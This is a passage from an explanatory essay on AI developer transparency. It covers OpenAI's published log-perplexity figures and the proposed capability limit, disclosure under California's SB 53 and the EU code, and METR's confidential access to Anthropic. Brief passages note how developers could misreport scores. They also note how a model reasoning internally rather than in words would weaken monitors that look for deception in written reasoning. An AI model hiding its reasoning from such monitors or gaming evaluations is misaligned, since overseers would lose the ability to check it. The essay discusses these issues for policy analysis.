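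The model also excludes agreements between the teams. In the example, racing gives the leader an expected value of 0.4 and the other team 0.2. If both kept a promise of complete safety, they would get 1 and 0.5. Each would want to check that the other was keeping the promise, so they would need information about each other's precautions as well as their capabilities.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

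In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on his company's progress to try to start such an agreement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading developers usually treat such data as trade secrets.

The figures concern pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text). OpenAI tests the model on text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the model's *log-perplexity*, and a lower number means better predictions.

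Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own computer code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

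Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

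In Bostrom's terms, this is openness about capabilities, one of the kinds he was unsure about. Rivals learn from it how far ahead OpenAI is, but little about how it got there. The *Racing to the Precipice* model suggests that the disclosure could make a close race worse if other developers publish nothing and agree to nothing. If they respond with their own figures, they can start negotiating where to set a limit.

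Microsoft responded by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin argued that the figures couldn't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to release them, but one company may have more to lose than another. Anthropic also had a legal reason for caution, because it had just sold shares to the public and securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December.

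Log-perplexity would be an awkward limit because it doesn't measure abilities that models gain after pretraining, such as reasoning at length before they answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them. Developers could obey a limit on pretraining and keep racing with other methods. Most developers also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

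They would also have an incentive to cheat. A developer close to the limit could make its model look weaker by reporting its score on text that the model finds unusually difficult. To catch this, somebody would need to run the test on the developer's actual models, including unreleased ones. An agreement therefore requires the company to let in a trusted outsider, but not to publish its training methods.

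### Telling regulators without telling the public

Defenders of secrecy similarly argue about oversight in general that a developer can give sensitive information to regulators and vetted evaluators, who can check the developer's claims without passing the information to competitors or criminals.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only some staff see the most sensitive material. When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, METR read the full version and judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers could then have more confidence in the public version without seeing the redacted material.

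Current disclosure laws mix publication with confidential reporting. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Both are exempt from California's public records law.

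Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as well as details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting. Companies that sign it give their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information. Under the code, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define what this means in practice.

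These exemptions work well for the imaginary laboratory in California that halved its computing costs. Under SB 53 it could remove the method from its risk report and say that it had removed a trade secret about training. Readers don't need to know the method, because the risk comes from what the laboratory does with the savings. If it trains a much more capable model, it can describe that model's abilities and test results without explaining how it made training cheaper.

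Sometimes the design a laboratory keeps secret is itself a source of risk. A laboratory might save money, for example, with a model that does more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in words. Engineers who look for signs of deception in the model's written reasoning would then have less to read, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust that check too much. This matters because Anthropic does not let even METR, the evaluator with the best access to the company, see the architecture of its models.

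SB 53 also gives readers no good way to challenge an excessive redaction. California's attorney general can enforce the law, but a reader who sees "trade secret" cannot tell whether the missing paragraph contains a training method or an embarrassing test result. METR's October agreement with Anthropic works better because METR staff can read the material and say publicly if they think the company removed too much.

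Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the bank examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but they don't need publicity to have an effect because regulators can order a bank to change its practices. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so if it finds a serious problem and the company refuses to act, publication is its main means of applying pressure.

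There are also very few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners with established procedures. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute.

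### Who gains power from secrecy

Confidential reporting leaves the most important knowledge with a few companies, evaluators and officials. Some of it concerns models that outsiders can't use. When Anthropic released its Haiku 5.5 model, it reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. People who study only released models may therefore underestimate how fast the companies are moving. A government that learns this privately can prepare for it or use it, while voters and other countries don't know there is anything to discuss.

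Krakovna wrote in 2016 that many people feared the concentration of power in one company, which could decide an advanced AI's values. Others worried more about misuse if a developer released such a system to everybody. Anyone with enough computing power could run the released code, and it would be hard to stop it from spreading across the internet. Krakovna thought both extremes were bad.

Open release may also do less to spread power than its supporters hope. A small company that downloads a frontier model can run a few copies of it, while a developer with a large data centre can run thousands. But a few copies may be enough for a criminal to attack a hospital's computers. Open weights could therefore make attacks easier without giving ordinary people much influence over the largest developers.

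People who want to limit those developers' power could ask them to publish test results, incident reports and the reasons for decisions, but not weights. Journalists, legislators and rival experts could then question a company, and attackers would get much less help than the weights would give them. Krakovna warned that outsiders struggle to verify how much a company is sharing. The US Congress could overcome this difficulty with a subpoena. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested using one on Anthropic, and thezvi wants members of Congress to see METR's full report. Those members could then question the company about the missing evidence, in private where necessary, and voters could hold the members responsible for how they responded.
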